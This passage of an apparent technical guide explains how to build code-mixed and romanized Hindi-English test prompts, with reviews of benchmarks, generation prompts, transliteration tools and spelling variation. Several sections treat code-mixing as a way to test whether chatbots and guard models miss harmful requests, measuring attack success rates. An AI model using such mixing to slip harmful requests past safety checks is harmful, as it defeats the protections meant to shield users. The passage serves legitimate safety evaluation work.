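A better method would count how often real speakers switch single nouns, longer phrases and verbs with "karna", then choose candidates in those proportions. Rizvi and colleagues suggested learning such patterns but had not added this to GCM, partly because it needs part-of-speech taggers for mixed text. Hamed and colleagues instead trained a model on about 2,200 real mixed sentences to predict which words speakers would switch. Bilingual speakers rated its output natural more often than output from either theory, followed by random substitution and then the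 dictionary method. But training such a model requires real mixed text with translations, which few language pairs have.

### Objections to the two theories

Bhat and colleagues concluded that their versions of both theories are "neither sound nor complete", meaning that the programs produce some sentences that speakers reject and miss others that speakers accept. This finding makes it hard to agree with *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (2026), which relies on the Matrix Language Frame for a Romanian dataset and states that the framework guarantees grammatical and coherent switches.

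The Equivalence Constraint assumes that each grammatical rule in one language has a counterpart in the other that differs only in order, but real languages do not match this closely. Pratapa and colleagues handled this by merging any mismatched parts into one unit. This worked for English and Spanish, whose grammars are similar, but it would merge more parts for Hindi and leave fewer places to switch. Winata, Madotto and colleagues also cite evidence that such constraints are not universal, especially for languages with very different grammars. Their shortcut of avoiding crossed links makes the constraint easier to apply but does not solve this problem, because speakers may still switch where the orders differ.

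The main complaint about the Matrix Language Frame is that linguists can't always tell which language is the matrix. *A Survey of Code-switching* (2023) reports that the criteria are ambiguous, and that different ways of identifying the matrix language agree reliably only for sentences with simple insertions. This ambiguity matters less for building data than for analysing it, because the builder chooses the matrix language in advance. But the method can't reproduce sentences in which neither language clearly provides the frame, so a team that finds many of these in its sample needs another source for them.

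The theory is also vague about which words can't switch, so Bhat and colleagues had to decide several cases themselves. Its ban on lone function words seems too broad for present-day Hinglish. The only English word in "Any chattra isse samaj sakta hai" ("Any student can understand this") is the determiner "any", yet the sentence averaged 3.2 out of 5 for how likely it was to be used. Bhat and colleagues suggest that the limits on switching may have loosened since Joshi described them in 1985, based on Marathi and English.

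Some linguists reject special rules for switching. The survey describes theories by Jeff MacSwan, and by Shahrzad Mahootian and Beatrice Santorini, in which only the grammars of the two languages limit switching. Testing this idea by computer would require parsed collections of mixed text, which are rare.

People who build data can reply that a rule is useful if it produces better sentences than random substitution, even if it isn't a complete theory. The evidence on naturalness suggests that both theories meet this standard. *The Impact of Code-switched Synthetic Data Quality is Task Dependent* (2025) reports that bilingual speakers in Pratapa and Choudhury's comparison preferred sentences based on the theories to those made by word replacement. However, natural sentences are not always the most useful for training. The same paper describes a 2023 study in which people preferred sentences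 that followed the Equivalence Constraint, but random replacement gave better results in language modelling and speech recognition. Pratapa and colleagues, on the other hand, had found that theory-based data improved a language model.

Whether a switch is acceptable also depends on the reader. The five judges who rated "Saturday is boring uss nazariye se" were all graduates aged 22 to 24, yet their scores for likely use ranged from 1 to 5. Bhat and colleagues propose that each bilingual community has its own limit on which switches it accepts, which changes over time. A team building a test for the bank's customers should therefore have some of those customers rate a small batch before it generates thousands of sentences with either set of rules.

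## Generating mixed sentences with language models

A language model can write "maine doodh buy kiya" without a parser, a word aligner or a special rule for light verbs, but its output is less predictable than a rule-based program's. With the same instruction, it may turn one request into ordinary Hinglish and slightly change the meaning of the next, so most of the work is choosing the model's input and checking its output.

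### From one request to several candidates

A team starts with a labelled seed prompt and a translation that a bilingual person has checked. For example, the seed might be "How do I remove a turmeric stain from white cloth?" and the Hindi translation "Safed kapde se haldi ka daag kaise hataun?"

1. Give the model both sentences, a few real messages from the intended users, and the specification, such as a Hindi frame, Latin letters and one to three English words.
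2. Ask for several versions.
3. Measure the mixing in each version, and compare its meaning with that of the English seed.
4. Have a native speaker choose a version and edit it.

The model might return these four candidates.

| Candidate | CMI | Switch points | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| White kapde se haldi ka stain kaise hatau? | 25 | 3 | Keep |
| White kapde se haldi ka daag kaise remove karu? | 22 | 3 | Keep |
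| How do I remove haldi ka daag from white cloth? | 30 | 2 | Reject, since the frame is English |
| White kapde ko clean kaise rakhu? | 33 | 3 | Reject, since it asks how to keep white cloth clean |

The scores alone would not have shown which two to reject. A speaker might then change "stain" back to "daag" in the first candidate if people around them say "daag". The sample messages should cover other subjects, or the model may copy their vocabulary. There should also be more of them than the three per language that Akinode and colleagues used.

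### Early results from plain prompts

The first experiments gave models no seed. Yong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting Multilingual Large Language Models to Generate Code-Mixed Texts*, asked five models for mixed sentences about food, family, traffic, artificial intelligence or the weather, with 210 prompts per model. Native speakers graded the mixing from 0 to 3, giving a 1 for loanwords, a 2 for nouns tied to the topic, and a 3 only for mixing at the level of phrases, clauses or parts of words.

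Two open models, BLOOMZ and Flan-T5-XXL, produced no code-mixing beyond loanwords and topic nouns. ChatGPT did best, but its results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Prompts that defined code-mixing worked best. Prompts that asked for a conversation between two bilinguals worked worst, and could produce one speaker who used only English and another who used no English. ChatGPT also put "nasi goreng" (fried rice) in every English-Indonesian answer about food, and described the Malay word "teruk" as Chinese.

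Yong and colleagues advised against using such text without extensive human checks. The models they tested are long out of date, but repetition and sensitivity to wording are still worth looking for in newer ones.

### Which language supplies the grammar

The most useful instruction seems to be about grammar. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rewrite English questions in four ways, and native speakers rated 100 questions per language pair from 1 to 5.

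| Instruction to the model | Naturalness | Accuracy of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the grammar of the non-English language | 3.88 | 4.45 |
| Mix naturally, with no further rule | 3.68 | 4.22 |
| Replace random words or phrases, up to half the text | 3.53 | 4.27 |
| Keep English grammar | 2.99 | 3.98 |

The scores behind these averages vary widely by language. Hindi-English questions in Devanagari with Hindi grammar scored 4.93 for naturalness, while Toba Batak, a language of Sumatra, scored no higher than 2.71 under any instruction. The first instruction wasn't always the best, since speakers preferred random replacement for romanized Marathi.

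EZSwitch, an earlier method from *Linguistics Theory Meets LLM* (Kuwanto, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), uses linguistic theory to choose which words to give the model. It translates the sentence, aligns the words and keeps only the pairs whose links cross no others, which is the simplified form of the Equivalence Constraint described in the last section. It then gives a model the original sentence, an example of mixing and the selected words, with an instruction to include them. For "I bought milk", only the pair "I" and "maine" would qualify. The model could still write "maine milk kharida", because it is told which words to include but not where to switch.

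EZSwitch did not consistently beat plain prompting in human ratings, although Kuwanto and colleagues claim a significant improvement. They tested three small models on 150 sentences each for Hindi, Tamil and Malayalam, and raters scored accuracy and fluency from 1 to 3. When the model started from an English sentence, every method scored between about 1.3 and 1.4. When it started from the Indian-language sentence, plain prompting with Llama 3 8B scored 2.23 for accuracy and 2.14 for fluency, compared with 1.76 and 1.69 for EZSwitch. Using human translations raised EZSwitch's accuracy score only to 1.80, so poor machine translation was probably not the main problem. EZSwitch requires the model to include particular words, which may have made the sentences awkward.

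The choice of starting sentence mattered more than the theory did. Kuwanto and colleagues suggest that models have seen more text in which English words appear in Indian-language sentences, though they also think their raters may have judged the two directions differently. Together, the effect of the starting sentence and the GPT-5.2 ratings are a good reason to have the model start with the Hindi translation and add English to it.

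### CodeMixBench's automatic filters

*CodeMixBench* also drew on the Equivalence Constraint but left the model to apply it. The prompt gave GPT-4 Turbo the same sentence in two languages and told it to replace randomly selected words or phrases where the two structures matched, and to list its replacements. The sentences came from existing tests of knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness and from translated talks. GPT-4 Turbo had also translated the mathematics and truthfulness questions.

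The generated texts then went through three filters. The first removed texts with an M-index or switch-point fraction below 0.1, a threshold low enough that a 20-word sentence with a single inserted word would pass. The second converted the mixed text and both originals into numerical representations of their meaning and required a similarity of at least 0.8 between each pair. For the third, GPT-4 Turbo rated each text's naturalness, coherence and readability from 1 to 3, and a score of 1 on any of them disqualified the text.

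This left 22,356 items in 22 datasets. The mathematics set has 4,367 of a possible 5,276 items (1,319 problems in four language pairs), so about 17% were lost if the model attempted all of them. Losses like this need checking in safety data, because the missing items may be longer, harder to translate or more harmful than the rest.

Winata, Anugraha and colleagues criticize the method for replacing words without regard to grammar and for lacking human evaluation. The first criticism is a little harsh, since the prompt does mention matching structures. The second is more serious, because only the model that wrote the text judged its naturalness.

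### Indi-RomCoM's three levels of mixing

*Indi-RomCoM* offers much closer control over which words change. It takes 100 English items for each of seven tasks and provides versions in Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Tamil at three levels of mixing, for a total of 8,400 items. For tasks that existed only in English, Google Translate produced a first draft and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refined it. Claude then replaced English words with Indian-language ones according to five categories, and people checked the results for meaning.

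| Category | Example | Levels at which it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Task labels and specialist terms | "quality" | 25%, 50%, 75% |
| Connectives | "but" | 50%, 75% |
| Concrete nouns related to the topic | "police" | 50%, 75% |
| Function words | "the", "is" | 75% |
| Whole predicates | "I cannot give a response" | 75% |

Names, numbers, mathematical symbols and step labels never change, because altering them could break the task. Finally, conversion programs put the Indian-language words into Latin letters, except where an existing dataset already had a romanized version. This conversion can produce strange spellings. In a published Tamil example, "kelvi" ("question") appears as "ghelvi", and the word for "verifiable" appears as "jharibharghghaghghudhiya", which no Tamil speaker is likely to type.

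The percentages are names for the levels, not measurements. Indi-RomCoM reports these mean scores under the name Code-Mixing Index.

| Task | 25% level | 50% level | 75% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | 0.851 | 0.805 | 0.981 |
| Word analogy | 0.423 | 0.470 | 0.503 |
| Question decomposition | 0.179 | 0.211 | 0.365 |
| Paraphrase detection | 0.080 | 0.186 | 0.195 |
| Inference between two sentences | 0.004 | 0.114 | 0.138 |
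| Mathematics | 0.084 | 0.099 | 0.152 |
| Sentiment | 0.028 | 0.078 | 0.094 |
| All tasks | 0.249 | 0.294 | 0.360 |

The toxicity scores are the share of replaceable English words that Claude replaced. This share can reach 1, whereas the standard index stops at 0.5 for two languages. The standard index rises and then falls as Claude replaces more words, because a fully replaced text is in one language again. If each replacement swaps one word for one word, a score of 0.981 leaves less than 2% of the text in English, and the standard index would be at most about 0.02. The toxicity items at the "75%" level would then be almost entirely in Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil.

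The amount of mixing at each level also varies by task. At the 25% level, Claude replaced about two words in five in the analogies but only one in 250 in the inference task, which left the text effectively in English. The analogies at their lightest level are more heavily mixed than five of the other tasks at their heaviest. Without the toxicity task, the averages for the three levels fall to 0.13, 0.19 and 0.24. The target ranges were 0.15–0.35, 0.35–0.60 and 0.60–0.85, and the upper two levels missed their targets even with the toxicity task included.

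The prompt for Claude may explain part of this, because it sets the number of replacements per sentence regardless of length: one to three at the lowest level, three to six at the middle one and six to ten at the highest. Six replacements are half of a 12-word sentence but a fifth of a 30-word one. The prompt also defines the categories differently from the published scheme. It specifies connectives and function words at the 25% level, but all 6,925 recorded replacements at that level were task labels and specialist terms. A team that reuses the prompt may therefore get a different dataset.

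Indi-RomCoM states that in its toxicity items only the label and the explanation or refusal are mixed, never the toxic text itself. Short stock refusals would help explain the high scores. However, the published example of a toxic item is an insult in romanized Hindi with an English noun. It is therefore unclear how many of the harmful texts that models missed were mixed, so the models' low scores on this task are weaker evidence about mixed requests than they first appear.

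The same caution applies to the claim that accuracy falls as mixing increases. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.7% in English and 63.4%, 61.9% and 61.2% at the three levels of mixing, from lightest to heaviest. Most of the loss therefore came at the lightest level, where several tasks had hardly changed. The instructions changed along with the items, which may explain some of the loss. Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B have identical accuracy figures throughout, probably because someone copied a row by mistake.

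### What the human validation measured

Indi-RomCoM had two native speakers per language rate the naturalness of its text from 1 to 3. It reports how well the raters agreed but not their ratings, so they could have agreed that the text was unnatural. Average kappa was 0.615, which the paper calls moderate, but every kappa for a single task, language and level is exactly 0 or exactly 1. The average therefore combines perfect agreement in some cases with none beyond chance in others, which suggests very few ratings or very little variation among them.

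The other check used ChrF, which counts the character sequences that two texts share. The mixed text at the 50% level averaged 67 out of 100 against the English source. This score mostly shows how much English remained, because unchanged English text would score 100 and a perfect Hindi translation would score close to 0, but the paper treats it as evidence that the meaning survived. ChrF would be more useful for comparing a mixed sentence with a bilingual writer's version of the same sentence.

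### Harmful prompts built from recent news

*Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, from Cohere Labs, describes a volunteer project that based its safety prompts on existing datasets and recent news about seven kinds of harm, ranging from cybercrime and fraud that uses AI to hate speech and war. The volunteers used recent news because models may have been trained on prompts from older benchmarks, and they wanted material that models were less likely to recognize.

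The volunteers filtered these prompts, generated English-Hindi and English-Romanian versions, and had native and near-native speakers check them by hand. They then removed duplicates before dividing the prompts into training and test sets. Chinese and Indonesian versions were still in progress. The project's account omits the name of the generator, the numbers of prompts checked and rejected, and how often the speakers agreed. Although other teams can copy the order of the steps, they can't judge the quality of the result without these details.

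The quality of the mixed prompts affects how to interpret the project's main finding. In about 30% of its responses, Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, replied in the wrong language, translated the prompt or produced nonsense, neither refusing nor giving a harmful answer. Cohere Labs reports that a simple safe-or-unsafe count would rate the model 96% safe, although it refused only 66% of the time. The separate category for confused responses is therefore useful. The confusion may come from the model, as the volunteers believe, but awkward prompts could also cause some of it. Running the same requests in plain English and plain Hindi, and having speakers rate the mixed versions, would help distinguish these causes.

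### When the generator refuses or softens a request

Commercial models are trained to avoid harmful content, which makes them unreliable at rewriting it. In *Small Wins Big*, Majumder and Sen (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to translate English news headlines and tweets into Hinglish. Although the material was fairly mild, the model refused a small number on subjects such as politics, body shaming and warfare, and they translated those by hand. Refusals are probably much more common when the seeds are requests for help with a crime. Two annotators also checked a random sample of 350 translations and found 15% unsatisfactory.

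When a generator refuses to rewrite some harmful requests, mixing can appear to make a chatbot less safe even if it has no effect. Suppose a chatbot answers 10 of 100 harmful English requests, an attack success rate of 10%. A generator from the same model family refuses to rewrite 50 of the requests, all of which the chatbot also refuses. If mixing has no effect, the chatbot answers 10 of the remaining 50, or 20%. Comparing that with the original 10% would suggest that mixing had doubled the risk. Comparing the English and mixed versions of the same 50 requests gives 20% for both.

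The fair comparison still leaves out the requests that the generator refused. A team can have bilingual writers write those, as Majumder and Sen did. But if people write only these harmful requests and a model writes everything else, a classifier could learn to treat human style as a sign of harm. The writers should therefore produce about the same share of the harmless items as of the harmful ones.

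Softening is harder to notice because the model returns a fluent sentence. For example, given the harmless seed "How do I get out of my gym contract without paying the fee?", the model could return "Gym contract cancel karne ka process kya hai?" ("What is the process for cancelling a gym contract?"), which keeps the subject but drops the wish to avoid the fee. A harmful request softened in this way could become harmless but keep its harmful label, and a harmless answer to it might then be counted as a successful attack.

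Neither Indi-RomCoM nor the Cohere project reports how often this softening happened. A similarity filter may miss it because the two sentences share most of their content. Softening can also begin during translation, and then the mixed version will match the already softened Hindi. The reviewer should therefore compare each version with the original English and confirm that it keeps the action, the target and any conditions.

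### Repeated nouns

Some methods insert only nouns by design. *Lost in the Mix* (2025) describes a procedure in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet first replaces the nouns in a sentence with blanks, then fills each blank with a word from the other language's version. A second variant replaces random words instead. Other generators may default to inserting nouns without instructions to do so, as models did in 2023.

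Bilingual speakers also switch nouns more than other words, so a high share of nouns is not a fault in itself, but a generator that keeps inserting the same few nouns is a problem. If half the inserted words in a dataset are "help", "process" and "account", a model can learn to handle those three words rather than mixing in general. A team can check for this by asking the generator to list its replacements, as *CodeMixBench* did, and comparing the most frequent ones with the words most often switched in real messages.

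The language of the word that reveals the harm in a harmful request also matters. A guard model trained mostly on English may recognize that word in English but miss it in Hindi. A generator that always leaves the word in English could therefore make the guard look better than it is, while one that always translates it could make the guard look worse. The dataset should include both kinds of sentence and record which language the word is in.

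### One model family in several roles

When a language model generates test sentences, related models may understand them more easily than other models do, and a model used as a judge may give higher scores to text that resembles its own. Benchmarks commonly use the same model, or related models, in more than one of these roles. GPT-4 Turbo generated and filtered the tests in CodeMixBench and was also evaluated on them. For Indi-RomCoM, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the items that Claude Opus 4.6 answered, and GPT-4o judged the longer answers of models that included GPT-3.5 Turbo.

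The published results don't settle how much this matters. On CodeMixBench's mathematics problems, GPT-4 Turbo lost 1.8 points on average between English and the mixed versions, compared with 2.2 for GPT-4o, 3.3 for Llama 3 70B and 5.2 for Mixtral 8x22B. The smaller losses for OpenAI's models could reflect an advantage for the generator's family, but they could also reflect greater ability in other languages. In Indi-RomCoM, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.5 points at the highest level and Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 7.3, so Claude gained no obvious benefit from being tested on text from a related model.

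It is safest to use different model families to generate the sentences, respond to them and judge the responses. Where that isn't possible, a team can have a second family rewrite a sample of the same seeds and run the test again. If the ranking of the tested models changes, the original ranking depended partly on which family wrote the sentences.

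## Romanizing text and converting it back to its native script

Much translated and generated Hindi is in Devanagari, so a team that wants romanized prompts has to convert it. Software can do this quickly, but it tends to use one spelling for each word, while people use several.

### Why there is no single correct spelling

*Processing South Asian Languages Written in the Latin Script* (Roark, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues, 2020) notes that South Asian languages have no standard romanization system in common use comparable to pinyin for Chinese. People write roughly what they hear, so their spelling varies with accent and personal habit. In the comments on one blog post, the Hindi word भ्रष्टाचार ("corruption") appeared as "bhrastachar", "bhrashtachar", "barashtachaar" and "bharastachar". People can also romanize the same written syllable differently from word to word. Hindi speakers usually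 write सं as "sam" in "sampurn" ("complete") but as "san" in "sanskrit", because the following consonant affects the sound.

Arabic speakers often use digits for sounds that have no Latin letter. They write 7 for ح and 3 for ع, which look similar to the digits. The word حبيبي ("my dear") can be written "7abibi" or "habibi", and عربي ("Arabic") can be "3arabi" or "arabi". A cleaning program that deletes digits would turn "7abibi" into "abibi". Arabic dialects lack a standard spelling in Arabic script, so there may be no single correct form to convert back to.

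### Rules, trained models and prompts

The simplest converter is a table that gives a Latin equivalent for each letter. Gharami, Muhtaseem and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali*, used one to romanize Bengali Wikipedia. Their program splits a word into consonants and attached vowel signs, looks up each part, and adds an "a" after some consonants that have no written vowel. These rules turn কথা ("word") into "katha", but Bengali speakers pronounce the first vowel more like "o", and one of the paper's test sentences spells the word "kotha". The table also gives "t" for both ত and ট, so the Latin letter alone doesn't show which was in the original. The advantage of a table is that a team can read the rules, correct them and get the same result every time.

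A sequence-to-sequence model learns from pairs of words instead. One part of the model processes the input letters, and another produces the output one letter at a time, using the letters it has already produced. In *Aksharantar*, Madhani, Parthan and colleagues (2022) trained a small model of this kind, IndicXlit, to convert romanized words into the native scripts of 21 languages. Pair n-gram models are an older alternative that needs less computation. They link the letters in each word pair, such as क with "k", and learn which links tend to follow one another.

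*Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (Benton, Gutkin and colleagues, 2025) shows how several converters render a Hindi sentence about 33 schools that closed last year.

| Converter | Output |
|---|---|
| IndicXlit | inmein 33 school pichhale saal hii bund hue hain |
| Pair model using sequences of four links | inmen 33 school pichhale sal hi band hue han |
| Pair model using sequences of two links | inamen 33 scool pichale sal hi bnd hue han |

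A Hindi speaker could read all three. "Bnd" looks like ordinary texting, but few people who know the English word would write "scool".

A general language model can also do the conversion from a prompt. Azam, Sadique and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Specialization*, told models they were transliteration experts, showed them an example and gave them a list of words to convert. Prompts can ask for a style, which a rule table can't follow. Gharami and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite imitate the way Hindi speakers spell in casual messages. But the model may translate a word instead of respelling it. Given "asieen" in a Marathi test, GPT-4o wrote आशियाई, the Marathi word for "Asian".

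### Measuring the errors

Researchers mostly use two measures, which Azam and colleagues define as follows:

Top-1 accuracy = 100 × (words whose first output exactly matches the reference) / (all words)

Character error rate (CER) = (edits needed to turn the output into the reference) / (characters in the reference)

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. In Devanagari, vowel signs and other marks count as characters.

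Suppose a program converts "kal bank band hai" ("the bank is closed tomorrow"). The reference is कल बैंक बंद है, but the program writes बैंड (a music band) instead of बंद ("closed"). Three of the four words match, so top-1 accuracy is 75%. Correcting the wrong word takes two edits, and the reference has 11 characters without spaces, so the CER is 2/11, or 0.18. Azam and colleagues instead calculate the CER for each word and average the results, which gives (0 + 0 + 2/3 + 0)/4, or 0.17.

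Neither measure shows whether an error matters. If the program had written बन्द, an accepted alternative spelling of बंद, its output would also have needed two edits and received the same scores. The problem is greater when a program converts text into Latin letters, where most words have several acceptable spellings. Benton and colleagues cite tests that compare each output with the closest of several human spellings. This is fairer, but a program can get a perfect score even if it always spells a word the same way.

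### What the datasets contain

| Dataset | Content | Size | Source of the romanized text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dakshina | Words and sentences from Wikipedia in 12 South Asian languages | About 350,000 native-script words and 120,000 sentences | Native speakers |
| Aksharantar | Word pairs in 21 Indian languages | 26 million pairs | Mostly mined from existing text |
| IndoTranslit | Hindi and Bengali texts | 1.78 million Hindi pairs and 975,000 Bengali pairs | Mostly rules |

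Roark and colleagues' Dakshina dataset has the most useful record of spelling variation. They asked native speakers how they would write a word in Latin letters, then whether they could think of other ways. The average number of spellings per word ranges from 1.7 in Sinhala to 4.2 in Gujarati and Urdu. Hindi's average of 1.8 doesn't prove that its spelling is more regular, because some annotators offered more alternatives than others. The dataset also records how many times annotators gave each spelling, but Roark and colleagues warn that these counts don't measure how common a spelling is. Annotators saw single words from an encyclopaedia, so the lists may lack chat shortcuts such as "h" for "hai".

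Aksharantar is far larger but has very little spelling variation. For the 11 languages that Benton and colleagues compared, it has 1.011 spellings per word, against 2.8 in Dakshina. About 93% of its pairs came from matching word lists, a method that mainly finds names and borrowed words. Human checkers found that 89% of the mined pairs were valid on average. For the manual part, Madhani and colleagues allowed each annotator up to four spellings per word and discouraged "frivolous" ones, such as those with doubled vowels. They set this limit because annotators in a pilot with a higher limit entered every spelling they could think of, including wrong ones. These rules suit a keyboard, which has to produce the right Hindi word, but they make the data tidier than real messages.

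Gharami and colleagues made the IndoTranslit dataset using their Bengali rules, a rule-based program for Hindi, and other sources. Gemini generated only about 150,000 of the dataset's pairs, by imitating casual spelling. Gharami and colleagues also claim that their converter outperforms IndicXlit, but they compare its BLEU score of 73.15 on IndoTranslit with IndicXlit's top-1 accuracy of 60.6 on Dakshina. BLEU measures overlapping sequences of words, which is different from top-1 accuracy, and the datasets also differ, so the comparison is very weak evidence for their claim.

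### Language models against a specialised converter

Azam and colleagues compared five language models and IndicXlit more fairly, by testing them on the same words in ten languages. They used Dakshina's word list and three of Aksharantar's, which cover frequent words (except in Urdu), Indian names and foreign names. The table shows their results averaged over the ten languages. The last column comes from a separate set of 100 words per language, in which they misspelled words by hand or added stray capital letters.

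| Model | Top-1 accuracy | Top-1 accuracy on altered spellings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 58.0% | 26.1% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on word pairs | 57.3% | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.3% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | Not tested |
| IndicXlit | 53.0% | 17.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.7% | Not tested |
| Mistral Large | 35.0% | Not tested |

GPT-4.5 had a higher average score than IndicXlit in every language except Kannada. But for most languages, half of the average comes from names, which are a small part of most requests to a chatbot. On frequent words alone, IndicXlit beat GPT-4.5 in five of nine languages, including Telugu, where it scored 84.7% to GPT-4.5's 78.5%. A team that converts ordinary prompts might therefore see less difference between the two than the averages suggest.

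The altered spellings were harder for all four models tested on them, and the fine-tuned GPT-4o did best. However, the researchers invented these alterations, such as "Teksas" for "Texas", and people who type quickly may alter spellings differently.

All of these tests convert single words from Latin letters into native script. They don't show which model is best at romanizing text, and the language models date from 2024 and early 2025, so a team would have to run a new comparison. Exact matching also understates the models' accuracy. GPT-4o lost credit for writing आवाजों instead of आवाज़ों ("voices"), though the only difference is a dot that many writers leave out.

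### Translating first and romanizing second

A team that starts from English prompts can ask a model for romanized Hindi directly, or get a Devanagari translation first and then romanize it. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), from NVIDIA and the Indian research group AI4Bharat, compares the two routes and reports that the direct one produced more invented content and leftover English. The teams therefore chose the two-step route for the romanized part of their training corpus, which covers 12 languages. They call this an initial human comparison, so it is a good reason to try the two-step route first but weak evidence of how much it helps.

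One likely explanation is that untranslated English words are easier to spot in a Devanagari sentence than in a romanized one. Translating into the native script first also lets a bilingual reader approve the translation before anyone deals with romanized spelling, and it provides an original to compare the romanized version with.

NVIDIA and AI4Bharat automated this comparison with Gemma 4 31B, which also produced the translations and romanized them. When they inserted errors into translations to test the model as a judge, it was worst at detecting omissions and leftover English, so a person still has to check for leftover English.

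The best time to add English to a mixed prompt is between the two steps. The loan question from earlier would then be "इस loan के लिए apply कैसे करना है?" before conversion. The script shows which words are Hindi, so the converter can romanize those and leave "loan" and "apply" alone. The result is "Is loan ke liye apply kaise karna hai?"

### Uses of back-transliteration

Converting romanized text back into its native script helps clean mined text. "Kya karna hai" and "kya krna hai" both become क्या करना है, which makes duplicates easier to find and lets a team search for a word without listing all its spellings. The converter should work on whole sentences, since a spelling such as "kam" can mean कम ("less") or काम ("work"). In tests by Roark and colleagues, a program got about 25% of Hindi words wrong when it converted each word separately and 11% wrong when it also used the rest of the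 sentence.

English words need separate treatment. Roark and colleagues give the example of a Bengali sentence about a computer command, "clear", which was originally written in Latin letters. Once the whole sentence is romanized, nothing distinguishes "clear" from the Bengali words, so a converter would put it into Bengali script. A team should tag English words first and always keep the original message, because the cleaned version loses the spelling that made the message useful to collect.

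Back-transliteration can also make training pairs like those BanglaShield's written forms provide. If a team converts real romanized messages into native script, the romanized side keeps its human spelling, and any machine errors are on the native-script side. But the converter can change the wording, so the two versions differ in more than script. In one of the worst results Gharami and colleagues report, their model turned "tum aa gaye" ("you came") into तुम पहुंच गए हो ("you have arrived"), which is close in meaning but uses a different verb.

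To check a romanized prompt, the team can romanize a Devanagari sentence, such as मुझे क्या करना है ("What do I have to do?"), convert it back and compare the result with the original. Large differences suggest that the first conversion damaged the text, although the second may also have introduced errors.

| Romanized version | Possible result after converting back | CER |
|---|---|---|
| mujhe kya karna hai | मुझे क्या करना है | 0 |
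| mujhe kya karana hai | मुझे क्या कराना है ("What do I have to get done?") | 0.07 |
| mje kya krna h | मजे क्या करना ह | 0.21 |

A filter that rejected every version with an error rate above 0.10 would keep the second, whose meaning has changed, and reject the third, which many Hindi speakers would read easily. A low error rate therefore does not prove that the meaning survived, and a bilingual reader should check small differences as well as large ones.

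### When a perfect round trip is a warning

Even people don't always recover the original text exactly from its romanized form. Roark and colleagues had native speakers romanize Wikipedia sentences and annotators convert them back to native script. The average character error rate (CER) was 0.054, ranging from 0.04 in Tamil to 0.084 in Sindhi. Some of the differences came from digits, punctuation, and names or borrowed words that have several native spellings. If thousands of machine-romanized prompts convert back without error, the program that romanized them probably uses one predictable spelling per word, which another program can easily reverse.

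Benton and colleagues describe how this regularity can mislead. An earlier team trained a program to identify the language of romanized text, using data from IndicXlit, which spelled each word the same way every time. The program was 96.0% accurate when IndicXlit had also romanized the test sentences, but only 80.4% accurate when people had romanized them. The drop may not be the same size for harm detection, but a guard model could also learn machine spellings and seem more reliable than it would be with real users.

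Keeping only prompts that come through the round trip unchanged makes the problem worse, because it removes spellings such as "mje" and "krna". It is better to have someone read each prompt that fails and remove it only if a word is wrong or the meaning has changed.

### Building in realistic variation

1. For each common word, list the spellings that people use, from Dakshina and from messages by the intended users. Take the proportions from the messages, since Dakshina's counts don't measure use.
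2. For words that aren't on the list, have a converter propose several spellings with a score for each, and choose among them at random in proportion to their probability.
3. Give each message an imaginary writer with consistent habits, such as dropping short vowels or doubling long ones, and choose spellings that fit.
4. Keep English words mostly in their usual spelling. In Dakshina's Tamil list, annotators gave "temple" three times and "tempil" once.
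5. Compare the finished text with human text and adjust the proportions.

Benton and colleagues carried out the second step by taking the eight best spellings and turning their scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Here s_i is the score of spelling i, and the sum covers all eight candidates. Their best system trained only on such synthetic data reached an F1 score (which combines missed and false identifications) of 85.4% on human-romanized text, compared with 74.7% for the previous best. They also changed the converter and the classifier, so sampling may not account for the whole gain. Roark and colleagues tested sampling more directly by training language models on Wikipedia text romanized with either the single best spelling or sampled ones. The models trained on sampled spellings predicted human-romanized text better in all 12 languages.

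Both teams sampled a new spelling each time a word appeared, so one sentence could combine the habits of several people. Consistent writers would look more like this:

| Writer's habit | "When should I go to the bank?" |
|---|---|
| Common full spellings | mujhe bank kab jana chahiye |
| Drops short vowels | mje bank kb jana chaiye |
| Doubles long vowels | mujhe bank kab jaana chaahiye |

These spelling habits shouldn't be absolute. The WhatsApp message about pregnancy quoted in the first section contains "krna" and "chaiye" twice each, but it has two spellings of "kya". A program can imitate this by following the writer's habit most of the time and occasionally choosing another spelling. Neither Roark and colleagues nor Benton and colleagues tested whether simulating consistent writers improves training, so a team should compare this method with ordinary sampling before relying on it.

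To compare the result with human text, a team can calculate how far the proportions differ for each common word:

Difference = ½ × Σ|h_i − c_i|

Here h_i is the share of spelling i in human messages, and c_i is its share in the constructed ones. Suppose people write करना as "karna" 60% of the time, "krna" 35% and "kerna" 5%, while the constructed data has 90%, 10% and 0%. The difference is ½ × (30 + 25 + 5), or 30 percentage points, so the constructed data needs many more examples of "krna". Comparing the human messages with a second sample of human messages shows how much difference to expect by chance.

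The team should also check how often a word that appears twice in one message keeps the same spelling, because sampling can match the overall proportions of spellings and still get this wrong. It can also run the same back-transliteration program on constructed and human messages that cover similar topics, using references that a bilingual reader has checked. If the program makes far fewer errors on the constructed messages, their spelling is probably still too regular.

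## Checking naturalness and preserved meaning

A prompt can match the specification for mixing and spelling but be something nobody would write, or its request can differ from the seed prompt's. A single quality score hides these problems because it combines four questions: whether the sentence is grammatical, whether a speaker would write it, whether the request is the same, and whether the harm label still applies.

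The answers can differ for a single sentence. Suppose the seed is the harmless question "I forgot the code for my suitcase, how do I open it?"

| Candidate | Grammatical? | Would a speaker write it? | Same request? | Same label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apne suitcase ka code bhool gaya, kaise kholu? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
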